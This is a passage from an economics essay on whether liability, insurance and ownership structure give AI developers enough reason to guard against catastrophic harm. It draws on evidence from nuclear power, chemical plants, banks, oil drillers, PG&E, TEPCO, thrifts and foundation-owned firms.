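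A developer's cover for harm to outsiders comes from several ordinary policies, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if an AI agent gave a customer wrong information or made an unauthorised purchase. General liability insurance might pay if a product containing the model injured someone. A few cyber policies might pay if the model created a security flaw. Few policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the accidents seen so far. Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

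Insurers are now changing that wording. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced a broader exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary policies, which applies to almost any use or development of AI. A developer whose whole business is AI would have little cover under such a clause.

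Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November 2026 AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, writes that most insurers are still silent on AI and that there is no common standard. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new clauses mean.

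Most of this concerns businesses that use AI, but it also affects developers, because a customer without insurance has more reason to demand that the developer cover its losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, and Anthropic's prospectus also mentions the rising cost of directors' insurance. Uncapped indemnities increase what the owners can lose from ordinary failures, but not what they can lose from a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway.

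AI developers' insurance policies are mostly secret. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower.

The same Financial Times report said that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims, or creating a *captive*, an insurance company that OpenAI would own. Under either method, the owners still have a reason to be careful, because they pay for every accident. But victims can't collect any more than before unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers.

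Catastrophes are largely uninsured with or without the new exclusions. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would rule out many claims after an attack on a power grid. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error. If one error leads to fifty lawsuits and the limit per claim is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

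Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI. But businesses' hesitation to use an uninsurable model also helps protect potential victims, because it restrains the developer. This restraint is crude, since an insurance exclusion applies to careful and careless developers alike.

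### When liability insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance can make the insured less careful because the insurer pays for an accident, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this effect depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the insured is.

In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person would pay $1,000 on average, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so some people will give up an activity that wasn't worth its risk to others.

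If the insurer can observe care, taking more care also lowers the premium. A precaution that lowers the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person only $100, but it cuts the premium by $500. If the insurer can't observe care, the premium stays the same whatever the person does, and the cover weakens the motive to prevent accidents. A person who spends $10,000 of the $100,000 on insurance also has only $90,000 left to lose.

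An insurer probably could not observe how much care an AI developer takes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurers may lack the expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, so she has a commercial interest in that figure, but if it is even roughly right, an insurer would learn little from its usual security checklist. Outside evaluators, like those Anthropic has begun to admit, could tell it much more.

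Shavell also shows why companies won't buy this cover voluntarily. The developer worth $1.5 trillion that might cause $5 trillion of harm faces a 0.13% risk at its chosen level of care, so $20 billion of cover would cost about $27 million. After a disaster, the insurer's money would go to the victims and the owners would still lose everything, so the owners would be paying for other people's benefit.

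If a law required this cover and the insurer could observe care perfectly, the company would act as if it had $1,520 billion at stake. In the earlier model, it would add about $26 million to the $4.0 billion it spends on care, and the remaining risk would fall only from 0.133% to 0.132%. The same cover would matter much more to a developer worth $5 billion, because it would multiply the sum at stake by five.

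### Whether developers could pay $20 billion

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies combine several policies. All American property and liability insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of spare capital for unexpected claims, less than a quarter of the harm in Ball's example.

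Trout then asks whether developers could pay $20 billion without insurance. If they could, compulsory insurance would add little to their ability to pay. Trout's answers used figures from mid-2025, several of which have since changed.

| Developer | Trout's view of a $20 billion claim, 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Could almost certainly pay | Unchanged |
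| OpenAI | Too little cash, but might raise more; valued at $300 billion | Reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic | Might go bankrupt unless investors added money; valued at about $60 billion | Up to about $250 billion in cash after its share sales |
| xAI | Better placed than most startups, because of Musk's wealth and its supercomputer | Part of SpaceX, which listed at $1.77 trillion |
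| Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere | Probably bankrupt | Probably still bankrupt |

Anthropic could now pay the $20 billion claim about twelve times over. This strengthens Trout's conclusion that insurers are better placed to correct a distortion other than inability to pay at the large developers. But that conclusion holds only for harms that insurers could cover, and a $5 trillion claim would be 250 times as large.

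Trout supports the conclusion with a thought experiment about whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. Trout's intuition is that they wouldn't, so Trout infers that other forces matter more. But Shavell's model also predicts little difference in behavior, because the extra cash hardly changes what the owners of a trillion-dollar company could lose. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show that the much larger uncovered harm is unimportant.

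Other forces also lead developers to take too little care. They are racing each other, and Trout points out that a safety discovery helps rivals who didn't pay for it. An AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company has too little reason to prevent one. Founders may also be overconfident. Trout cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.

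Competition already gives developers a commercial reason to fix some failures, such as a chatbot that loses customers by inventing company policies. It doesn't give them the same reason to prevent rare disasters, which is where Trout sees the best case for insurance. An insurer doesn't have to choose between spending on safety and spending on a better product, and it can require the same minimum precautions from every developer.

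That would require a law, since developers won't buy the cover voluntarily. Trout recommends requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised *mutual* (an insurer owned by its customers), and forbidding them to rely on a captive (an insurer owned by a single developer). Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which didn't fund the research but would presumably gain from more demand for AI insurance.

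Sceptics can point to insurers that cut prices to win customers, reduced inspections to box-checking or encouraged companies to hide information. A single mutual insurer would partly meet this objection, because developers couldn't leave a strict insurer for a lenient one. But the developers would own the mutual and might prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

### Shared liability in the nuclear industry

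American nuclear operators have worked under such a scheme for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers would not cover the full risk of a reactor accident and private companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. The act provides money for accident claims in two layers.

1. Each operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for its site.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large American reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. They pay in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million.

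With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate victims for losses above it (see *Proposals to make owners bear the uncovered loss*).

The second layer gives each operator a financial stake in other operators' safety. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. No accident has yet been expensive enough to require these payments. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer.

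Nine months after that accident, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each site roughly every two years. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The mutual that insures the plants themselves against damage requires membership of the institute and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer can therefore observe how much care each plant takes, as Shavell's model requires, through inspectors who know how to run a reactor.

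Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline can't be credited entirely to the institute.

AI developers would find it harder to inspect one another than nuclear plant operators do. Nuclear plants in different regions seldom compete for the same customers, and they use similar, well-understood equipment. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's safeguards would see a rival's most valuable secrets.

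### The liability cap as a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act object that its liability cap subsidises the hazard, because an operator pays nothing towards damage above the cap. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation in 1998 and reduced the figure to $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Every estimate depends on the probability of accidents worse than any the United States has had.

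A liability cap takes little from victims when the operator is a small company with one reactor that would go bankrupt paying more than the cap. The shared second layer may even give victims more than they could have collected from the operator alone. This defense fails for an AI developer worth far more than the cap, because the developer could pay victims more.

Suppose a law limited damages to $20 billion for the developer worth $1.5 trillion, and the company kept the rest of its value after an accident. In the earlier model, the first $1 billion spent on care would reduce the owners' expected losses by only about $80 million. They would therefore spend nothing, and the risk of a $5 trillion disaster would rise from 0.13% to 1%. Customers would presumably desert the company after such a disaster, but the owners would have reason to spend on care only if it lost more than $200 billion of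 its value.

Trout favours limited liability of this sort for a narrow class of AI catastrophes, together with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The cap weakens the developer's incentive to take care, so the insurer would have to make up for it, but the cap limits the insurer's losses too. Halving a 1% risk of the $5 trillion disaster is worth $25 billion to society but only $100 million to an insurer that would pay $20 billion. The $100 million might pay for a good team of inspectors, but it wouldn't compensate a developer for delaying a release worth $100 billion.

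## Evidence from other industries: what happens when owners bear more of the loss

The argument's second premise, that owners do not bear harm beyond the company's worth, matters only if they would act differently when they bore more of that harm. There has been no AI catastrophe to settle the question, but courts and legislatures have changed how much the owners of chemical plants, banks and oil companies can lose. If the theory of judgment-proof companies is right, these businesses should do less harm when their owners can lose more.

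### Chemical plants

Superfund, an American law passed in 1980, lets the Environmental Protection Agency charge the cost of cleaning up a toxic site to its owners and operators. Many plants belong to a subsidiary, a company owned by a parent company. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, federal courts disagreed about whether the parent had to. In some regions a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Bestfoods that a parent has to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the plant itself.

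The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups before and after the ruling. Over the next five years, toxic releases into the ground rose 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to plants in the second group. The rise was about 17% where the parent was a listed company. Plants without a parent, which the ruling couldn't affect, showed no change.

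The newly protected plants cut back by at least 15% on changes to equipment and processes that prevent pollution, but they did not produce more or employ more people. The effects came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, a sign of weak finances. Shavell's model predicts this, because a solvent subsidiary pays for its own cleanup whatever the rule on parent companies' liability. Akey and Appel also found that the effects were concentrated in companies whose executives' pay gained most from swings in the share price.

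The study's main weakness is statistical. Nearly nine in ten figures in the data are zeros, because most plants release a given chemical into the air or water and not into the ground. Akey and Appel dealt with the zeros in a common way, by adding one pound to every figure and taking logarithms. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) show in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* that this method can get even the direction of an effect wrong. When they reran the simplest of Akey and Appel's comparisons with a more suitable method, a rise of about 5% became a fall of about 5%. The new estimate has a wide margin of error, from a 27% fall to a 25% rise, so it doesn't refute the original finding, but it leaves the increase in pollution in real doubt. The finding on prevention is more secure, because it depends on whether a plant took a measure and needs no logarithm.

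Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal studied 7,400 businesses belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. Each extra corporate layer between parent and plant was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society. This doesn't show that layers cause pollution, because a group might place an already dirty plant further down its hierarchy without changing what the plant emits. Lee and Bansal also found that the distance between parent and plant was greater when the parent's home state had strict environmental rules. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some groups meant to protect themselves.

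These studies also matter for Alphabet and SpaceX, which have other businesses besides AI. After an AI disaster, a court could take those businesses only if the company that owns them were liable. A group that kept its AI developer in a separate, thinly funded subsidiary could probably limit its loss to that subsidiary.

### Banks

Until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders had *double liability*. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 lost the share and could owe the bank's creditors up to $100 more. A few states gave shareholders ordinary limited liability instead. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. It counted a bank as distressed if it suspended business, was taken over or had to raise emergency capital.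 Roughly 37% of banks with limited liability became distressed, compared with 29% of those with double liability.

These figures allow a rough check on Shavell's model. The face value of the shares made up about half of an average bank's equity, so double liability raised the most that shareholders could lose by about half. Double liability was associated with 22% less distress. In the earlier AI example, raising the owners' possible loss by half cuts the remaining risk by 33% on the exponential curve and by 18% on the curve where returns to care diminish faster. The 22% for banks falls between these two results, but this may be a coincidence, since banks failed in the Depression for many reasons.

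The comparison covers only twelve states, so a few local shocks could explain much of the gap. To allow for this, Aldunate and colleagues also used nationally regulated banks, whose shareholders had double liability everywhere. The estimated gap grew, but so did the uncertainty, and a gap that large would now arise by chance about one time in ten. Earlier studies disagreed with one another. One found that limited-liability states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises.

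In 1928 the two groups of banks had similar debts and cash reserves. If the limited-liability banks were taking more risk, the extra risk was in the quality of their loans or in gambles they made after their first losses, which depositors couldn't see.

In a summary of the study, Aldunate suggests that double liability worked mainly because bank managers were also large shareholders, and doubts that it would work as well now that shares are spread among many owners. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2019), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, come closer to testing the effect of managers' own exposure to losses. They studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, whose presidents owned many of the shares and had double liability. A president who had married before his state reformed its marriage laws also owned his wife's property, and could lose it if the bank failed. If he had married after the reform,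 her separate property was safe.

Banks run by the better-protected presidents borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to keep extending bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The difference was larger when the president's wife was richer. Men who married before a reform also differ in other ways from men who married after it. Koudijs and colleagues allowed for age, age at first marriage and place of residence, but some unmeasured difference may remain.

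The study also bears on the worry that liability makes companies too timid. Among about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census, those in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have adopted steam power, which needed a large investment. The link was the same whether protected or exposed presidents managed that capital. Greater liability seems to have discouraged bad loans without holding back this useful technology.

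### Oil wells and tankers

In 2001 Texas passed a law that required oil and gas drillers to buy a bond or similar cover for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers charged drillers more if they had few assets or a poor safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Part of the drop in violations came from the worst small drillers leaving the industry.

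Large drillers could already pay for their accidents, so the requirement changed little for them, which fits the theory. The study's weakness is that other changes affecting small drillers after 2001 could also have contributed to the improvement. The rule both gave small drillers more to lose and brought in insurers who examined their records, so the improvement can't all be due to the owners' exposure.

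Drillers have since found another way to avoid cleanup costs. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, report that American oil and gas wells often change hands as their revenue falls, and tend to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells produce about as much as before, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska in 1989. The next year, Congress raised the limit on shipowners' liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton of vessel (*U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, Oil & Gas Journal), and many states removed the limit altogether. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) found that the big oil companies then carried more crude in American waters than before, both in total and as a share of the trade. Industry observers had predicted that these companies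 would hand their cargo to small carriers with old ships and few assets.

Brooks explains this with an example. An oil company that ships its own cargo earns 79 on average, after paying for safety and expected damages of 1,000 per accident. A carrier with assets of only 500 would take less care, and the chance of an accident would double from 1% to 2%. If courts never make the oil company pay what the carrier can't, the two companies together earn 86, so the oil company hires the carrier. If courts always make it pay the shortfall, the two companies earn 76. The oil company therefore ships its own cargo if the chance of having to pay exceeds 70%. If an accident causes damage of 2,000, the threshold falls to 57%.

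Greater liability can therefore make a rich company bring a dangerous activity back under its own control, provided courts can hold it liable when its contractor fails. Brooks's evidence covers who carried the oil but not how much they spilled, and the 1990 law also required safer ships. In other hazardous industries, liability had the opposite effect. Brooks cites a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins that attributes a rise of about 20% in the number of small American corporations to companies trying to avoid liability. AI developers face a similar choice when they let smaller companies adapt and sell their models. How much developers care about those companies' safeguards will depend partly on whether a court would make the developers pay for a failure.

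### Two companies that owed more than they were worth

None of these studies covers a company that caused harm as large as its own value, but PG&E and Tokyo Electric (TEPCO) both did. In November 2018 a transmission line owned by PG&E, which supplies power to much of northern and central California, started a fire that killed 85 people and destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E estimated the claims from this fire and fires the year before at more than $30 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. TEPCO owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in March 2011.

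| | PG&E | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Over $30 billion in claims | About ¥23 trillion, by the government's estimate |
| Firm value just before | About $25 billion | About ¥3.4 trillion |
| Owners | Shares fell about 80% by the end of the bankruptcy | Shares fell over 90% in three months, and the state later took a majority of the votes |
| Lenders | Lost little | Lost nothing |
| Directors | Insurers paid $117 million to settle claims against them | Ordered to pay ¥13.3 trillion in 2022, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025 |
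| Victims | About 70% of their approved claims, partly from the sale of PG&E shares | More than ¥10 trillion in compensation, which the state advanced |

PG&E's owners kept part of the company even though fire victims were not paid in full. The settlement gave $13.5 billion to a trust for the victims, half of it in PG&E shares, so their compensation depended partly on the company's recovery. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million, but prosecutors charged no executives.

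TEPCO's shareholders asked the company's auditors to sue its former directors in November 2011 and went to court themselves the following March, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. They sought ¥22 trillion, including ¥8 trillion to decommission the Fukushima plant. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court held four of the five defendants liable, according to Fortune (2022). AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) describes the ¥13.3 trillion award as probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit. The four retired executives could have paid only a tiny fraction of it.

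In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. The case depended on a 2002 government earthquake assessment that pointed to a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres. The judges still found that the directors could not have foreseen the tsunami that struck, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, TerraDaily reports. In March 2025 that court had confirmed the acquittal of two former executives in the only criminal trial over the accident.

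Fukushima evacuees are still suing TEPCO. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered the company to pay about ¥90 million to 103 of 221 plaintiffs, an average of about ¥870,000 each, according to Jiji Press (*Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026).

Both companies had strong reasons to be careful. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for an accident without limit and regardless of fault, and California courts make a utility pay for property its equipment burns even if it wasn't careless. The owners stood to lose most of their money in a disaster, and they did lose it. The threat of losing the company therefore isn't always enough to prevent a disaster. These cases don't prove that liability fails, because the disasters it prevents don't appear in the news.

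### The expectation of a rescue

Owners have less to fear if they expect the government to save the company. A week after the Paradise fire, California's chief utility regulator said he couldn't imagine letting PG&E go bankrupt. The company's shares rose by more than a third the next day, adding over $3 billion to its value. Investors had bid up the shares in the hope of a rescue, but PG&E went bankrupt anyway. In 2019 the state set up a fund of about $21 billion for future fires, half of it from utilities' customers.

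Suppose the owners of the AI developer worth $1.5 trillion think there is an even chance that the government would step in after a $5 trillion disaster and leave them half their money. Their expected loss from the disaster falls to $1.125 trillion. In the earlier model, they would spend $3.5 billion on care instead of $4.0 billion, and the remaining risk would rise from 0.13% to 0.18%.

Lenders may matter more than shareholders. TEPCO's shareholders lost nearly everything despite the rescue, but its banks and bondholders didn't, because the state kept the company out of bankruptcy and advanced the money for compensation. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to charge a risky company more or turn it away, so it can borrow cheaply. In an earlier example, when a developer borrows half its value, the risk of catastrophe its owners will accept rises from 9.1% to 16.7%.

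The historical evidence on bankers comes from the 1860s and 1870s. Koudijs and colleagues point out that the government didn't insure deposits then and no bank was too big to fail, so depositors had good reason to watch their bank closely. Exposing a company's leaders to more loss might achieve less where everyone expects taxpayers to bail it out.

A government would have less reason to rescue an AI developer than an electricity company, because households can't switch to another grid, while most customers could move to a rival's model fairly quickly. The case for a rescue would be stronger if the government depended on that developer for its own defence, or if the developer's failure would endanger the banks and cloud companies that had financed it. A government can also pay victims without saving shareholders, as Japan largely did. This avoids much of the damage a rescue would do to owners'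 incentive to prevent a disaster, but it still weakens lenders' incentive unless they lose money too.

### Whether unpaid victims are rare

Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, argues that there are so few examples of companies failing to pay the people they injure that limited liability is "a phantom problem". In Schley's view, insurers, lenders, officers and directors all want the company to stay solvent, and their vigilance also protects potential victims. Schley also cites a study of California, where share prices did not rise when the state introduced limited liability around 1930, as they should have if the rule let companies push costs onto others.

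The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but recovered only part of each sum after the companies went bankrupt, as Akey and Appel note. A third of the oil and gas operators that went bankrupt in 2015 abandoned properties they still had a duty to clean up, according to a University of Texas thesis, *An “inescapable obligation”*. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined large bankruptcies between 2018 and 2020 and found that drillers held bonds worth $281 million against environmental liabilities they estimated at $1.6 billion. Public Citizen campaigns against the industry, but both figures come from the companies' side.

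Even in Texas, where the bond rule improved small drillers' behaviour, an advocate told the Texas Observer that taxpayers would have to pay to plug the wells that bankrupt companies leave behind. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), said there often isn't much left by the time a court considers environmental costs.

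Schley could reply that these debts are mostly owed to the public, not to injured people. But taxpayers are also outsiders who never agreed to the risk, and PG&E's victims were injured people who weren't paid in full. The evidence from share prices is also mixed. Shares in parent companies with many plants in the affected regions rose about 1% around the Supreme Court's hearing in Bestfoods, apparently because investors valued the protection, but they didn't rise around the ruling itself.

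The objection is even weaker for rare AI harms, because a harm that happens once in a century leaves no unpaid victims in most decades. Their absence is therefore poor evidence of how many there will be. Schley's argument is stronger for ordinary injuries. A large, insured company usually pays for those, and a leading AI developer would too.

### From frequent harms to rare ones

The studies of banks and drillers find that owners and managers with more to lose take fewer risks at others' expense, and the evidence from chemical plants probably fits too. The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI developers. Toxic releases happen every year and companies report them by the pound, so a manager who spends less on prevention can see the result. An AI developer whose safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would almost certainly see no catastrophe with or without them.

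Researchers also couldn't tell from AI releases alone whether shielding owners from losses makes catastrophe more likely. Aldunate and colleagues needed thousands of banks to detect a 29% difference in an event that happened to about a third of them. If shielding owners raised the chance of catastrophe by the same proportion, from 1% to 1.29% per release, a study would need about 21,000 releases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Any estimate for AI will therefore have to rely on theory and evidence from other industries.

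The closest comparison depends on the size of the harm relative to the company. For a copyright claim or a faulty product, Anthropic resembles a large Texas driller, which could already pay and hardly reacted when the rules changed, but for a $5 trillion cyberattack it resembles a small driller that could owe far more than it owns. The studies found their effects among small companies and weak subsidiaries, which suggests that making owners bear more of the loss would make even a very rich developer more careful about its worst risks. But double liability raised bank shareholders' possible loss by only about half. To cover a $16 trillion harm, the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion would have to bear more than ten times what they do now, and no study has tested an increase close to that.

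Exposure to losses also changes people's decisions only if they believe the danger is real. TEPCO's directors had an official assessment of the tsunami risk and did not act on it in time. If they thought the chance of such a tsunami was practically zero, facing a larger personal loss would not have changed their decision. The heads of leading AI developers say publicly that catastrophe is possible, so they should respond more to exposure than TEPCO's directors did, provided they think the danger applies to the model they are about to release.

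## Evidence from other industries: whether the form of ownership changes risk-taking

Banks and drillers took fewer risks when their owners had more to lose. A company can also change who owns it or who sits on its board, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, without changing how much its owners could lose. If the third premise is right and decision-makers act for the owners, a business without profit-seeking owners should take fewer risks than a similar one with them.

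Studies of public benefit corporations don't record accidents, so the evidence comes from other forms of ownership, mainly in banking, insurance, nuclear power and nursing care. This evidence is hard to interpret, mainly because companies choose their own form. If cautious people prefer to run companies without shareholders, those companies will be safer even if the form itself has no effect.

### Savings banks and insurers without shareholders

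American savings institutions, known as thrifts, take deposits and lend mostly for housing. Some are owned by shareholders, while others, called mutuals, belong to their depositors and have no shares to trade. Both kinds follow the same regulations, and when either fails, the federal deposit insurer bears most of the cost. A thrift's shareholders can therefore profit from risks whose losses would fall mostly on others, much as the owners of an AI developer can.

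Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, followed 1,160 thrifts with assets below $10 billion from 2007 to 2013. Of the mutuals, 2.3% failed, compared with 11.5% of the thrifts with shareholders. The gap narrowed but didn't disappear when they controlled for each thrift's capital, earnings and loans and for local unemployment and house prices. They estimated that an average thrift's chance of failure would have been 4.4% instead of 2.5% if every thrift had had shareholders.

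Even that may understate the effect of ownership, because ownership also influenced which loans a thrift made. Loans to builders and land developers were the only type that predicted failure. Between 2001 and 2006, the share of assets in these loans rose about 1.8 percentage points less at mutuals than at thrifts with shareholders.

Earlier studies found the same pattern. *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) showed that profits varied more at thrifts with shareholders than at mutual ones between 1982 and 1988. *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures* (Lamm-Tennant and Starks, 1993) found that claims as a share of premiums varied more at property and liability insurers with shareholders, which also sold relatively more cover in riskier lines of business and riskier states. Shareholders may push insurers towards risk, but it is equally possible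 that insurers in risky lines need shareholders, because a mutual can't easily raise new capital after a bad year.

Mutuals' caution is usually explained by their managers' incentives rather than by public spirit. Depositors seldom vote, and nobody can buy a mutual to replace its managers. The managers hold no shares, so they gain little if a gamble succeeds and may lose a comfortable job if it fails. The drawback, Balla and colleagues note, is that such managers can be inefficient or overpay themselves with little fear of dismissal.

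Since 1987 a mutual has been able to sell a minority of its shares to outside investors while its depositors keep control. The 2006 sample contained 67 of these hybrids. Only one failed, whereas about eight would have failed at the rate for thrifts with shareholders. The hybrids held less capital and more developer loans than other mutuals, so the outside money may have led them to take somewhat more risk. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the hybrids separated control from investment, but their outside investors held only a minority of the shares.

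### Thrifts that changed form

Conversions from mutual to stock ownership offer a better test, because researchers can compare a thrift with its own past. Esty found that thrifts moved into riskier assets and had more variable profits after they took on shareholders. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), Esty followed two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One remained a mutual, while the other converted and only then adopted a riskier strategy, which ruined it. The ruined thrift still paid large sums to its controlling shareholders.

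However, thrifts did not convert at random. Katerina Simons, in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied New England thrifts that converted around the property boom of the mid-1980s. The converted thrifts took more risk, lost more and failed more often than mutuals, even though selling shares had left them with plenty of capital. Simons concluded that a dominant motive for converting was apparently the ability to take more risk, rather than efficiency.

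If so, these thrifts wanted to take more risk before they converted. The mutual form had held them back, but forcing conversion on a mutual that did not want more risk might have changed very little. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 raises the same problem. If OpenAI now releases models faster, the new structure may have caused the change, or OpenAI's leaders may have wanted that structure because they already planned to move faster.

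Some studies of conversions found mixed results or no increase in risk. Jahera (2006) compared thrifts' finances before and after conversion and found no significant changes. Catherine Schrand and Haluk Unal, in *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management*, found that converting thrifts reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates, and that their credit risk then grew, though more slowly. They argue that a company with a limited capacity for risk will shed the risks that earn nothing and keep those that earn a return. Measuring only interest-rate risk would have suggested that shareholder ownership made thrifts safer.

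Balla and colleagues corrected for a different kind of selection. Of the 1,344 thrifts operating in 2001, 221 had disappeared by the end of 2006. Most of those had shareholders and had been bought by other institutions. The disappearances didn't seem to distort the results on developer loans or growth. But after the correction, the difference between mutuals and other thrifts on a broader measure of insolvency risk was no longer statistically significant. None of this explains why some thrifts had remained mutuals.

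### Companies that foundations own

An *industrial foundation* is a foundation that owns a business. The form is common in northern Europe and rare elsewhere. Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and Bosch have such owners, and the OpenAI Foundation is a similar American organization.

Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with companies under other kinds of owner in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundations rarely sold their companies. The companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. Their accounting profits were similar to those of listed companies, but they grew more slowly, which would be a serious handicap for an AI developer racing its competitors.

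Selection bias is a bigger problem with foundation-owned companies than with thrifts. A foundation usually receives its company from a founder who has already succeeded, so the comparison leaves out businesses that failed young. A founder who gives a company away to preserve it was probably already cautious. Foundations that own companies, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, also helped pay for *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), which is a reason to read it with some care.

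These measures also concern danger to the company, so they are weak evidence about danger to anyone else. Bosch, which belongs almost entirely to a charitable foundation, paid a €90 million fine in 2019 for supervisory failures that let carmakers use its software to cheat on diesel emissions tests. An owner who wants a business to last a century will avoid debts that could bankrupt it, but has less reason to worry about harm that nobody traces back to the company.

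OpenAI's foundation has less reason for caution than a typical industrial foundation, because its right to extra shares rewards it for a very large rise in the share price.

### Reactors and nursing homes under profit-seeking owners

The strongest evidence against a simple link between profit and danger comes from nuclear power. Around 2000, after several states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, so they gained little from running a reactor better. The new owners sold power at market prices and kept the extra profit from better operation, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

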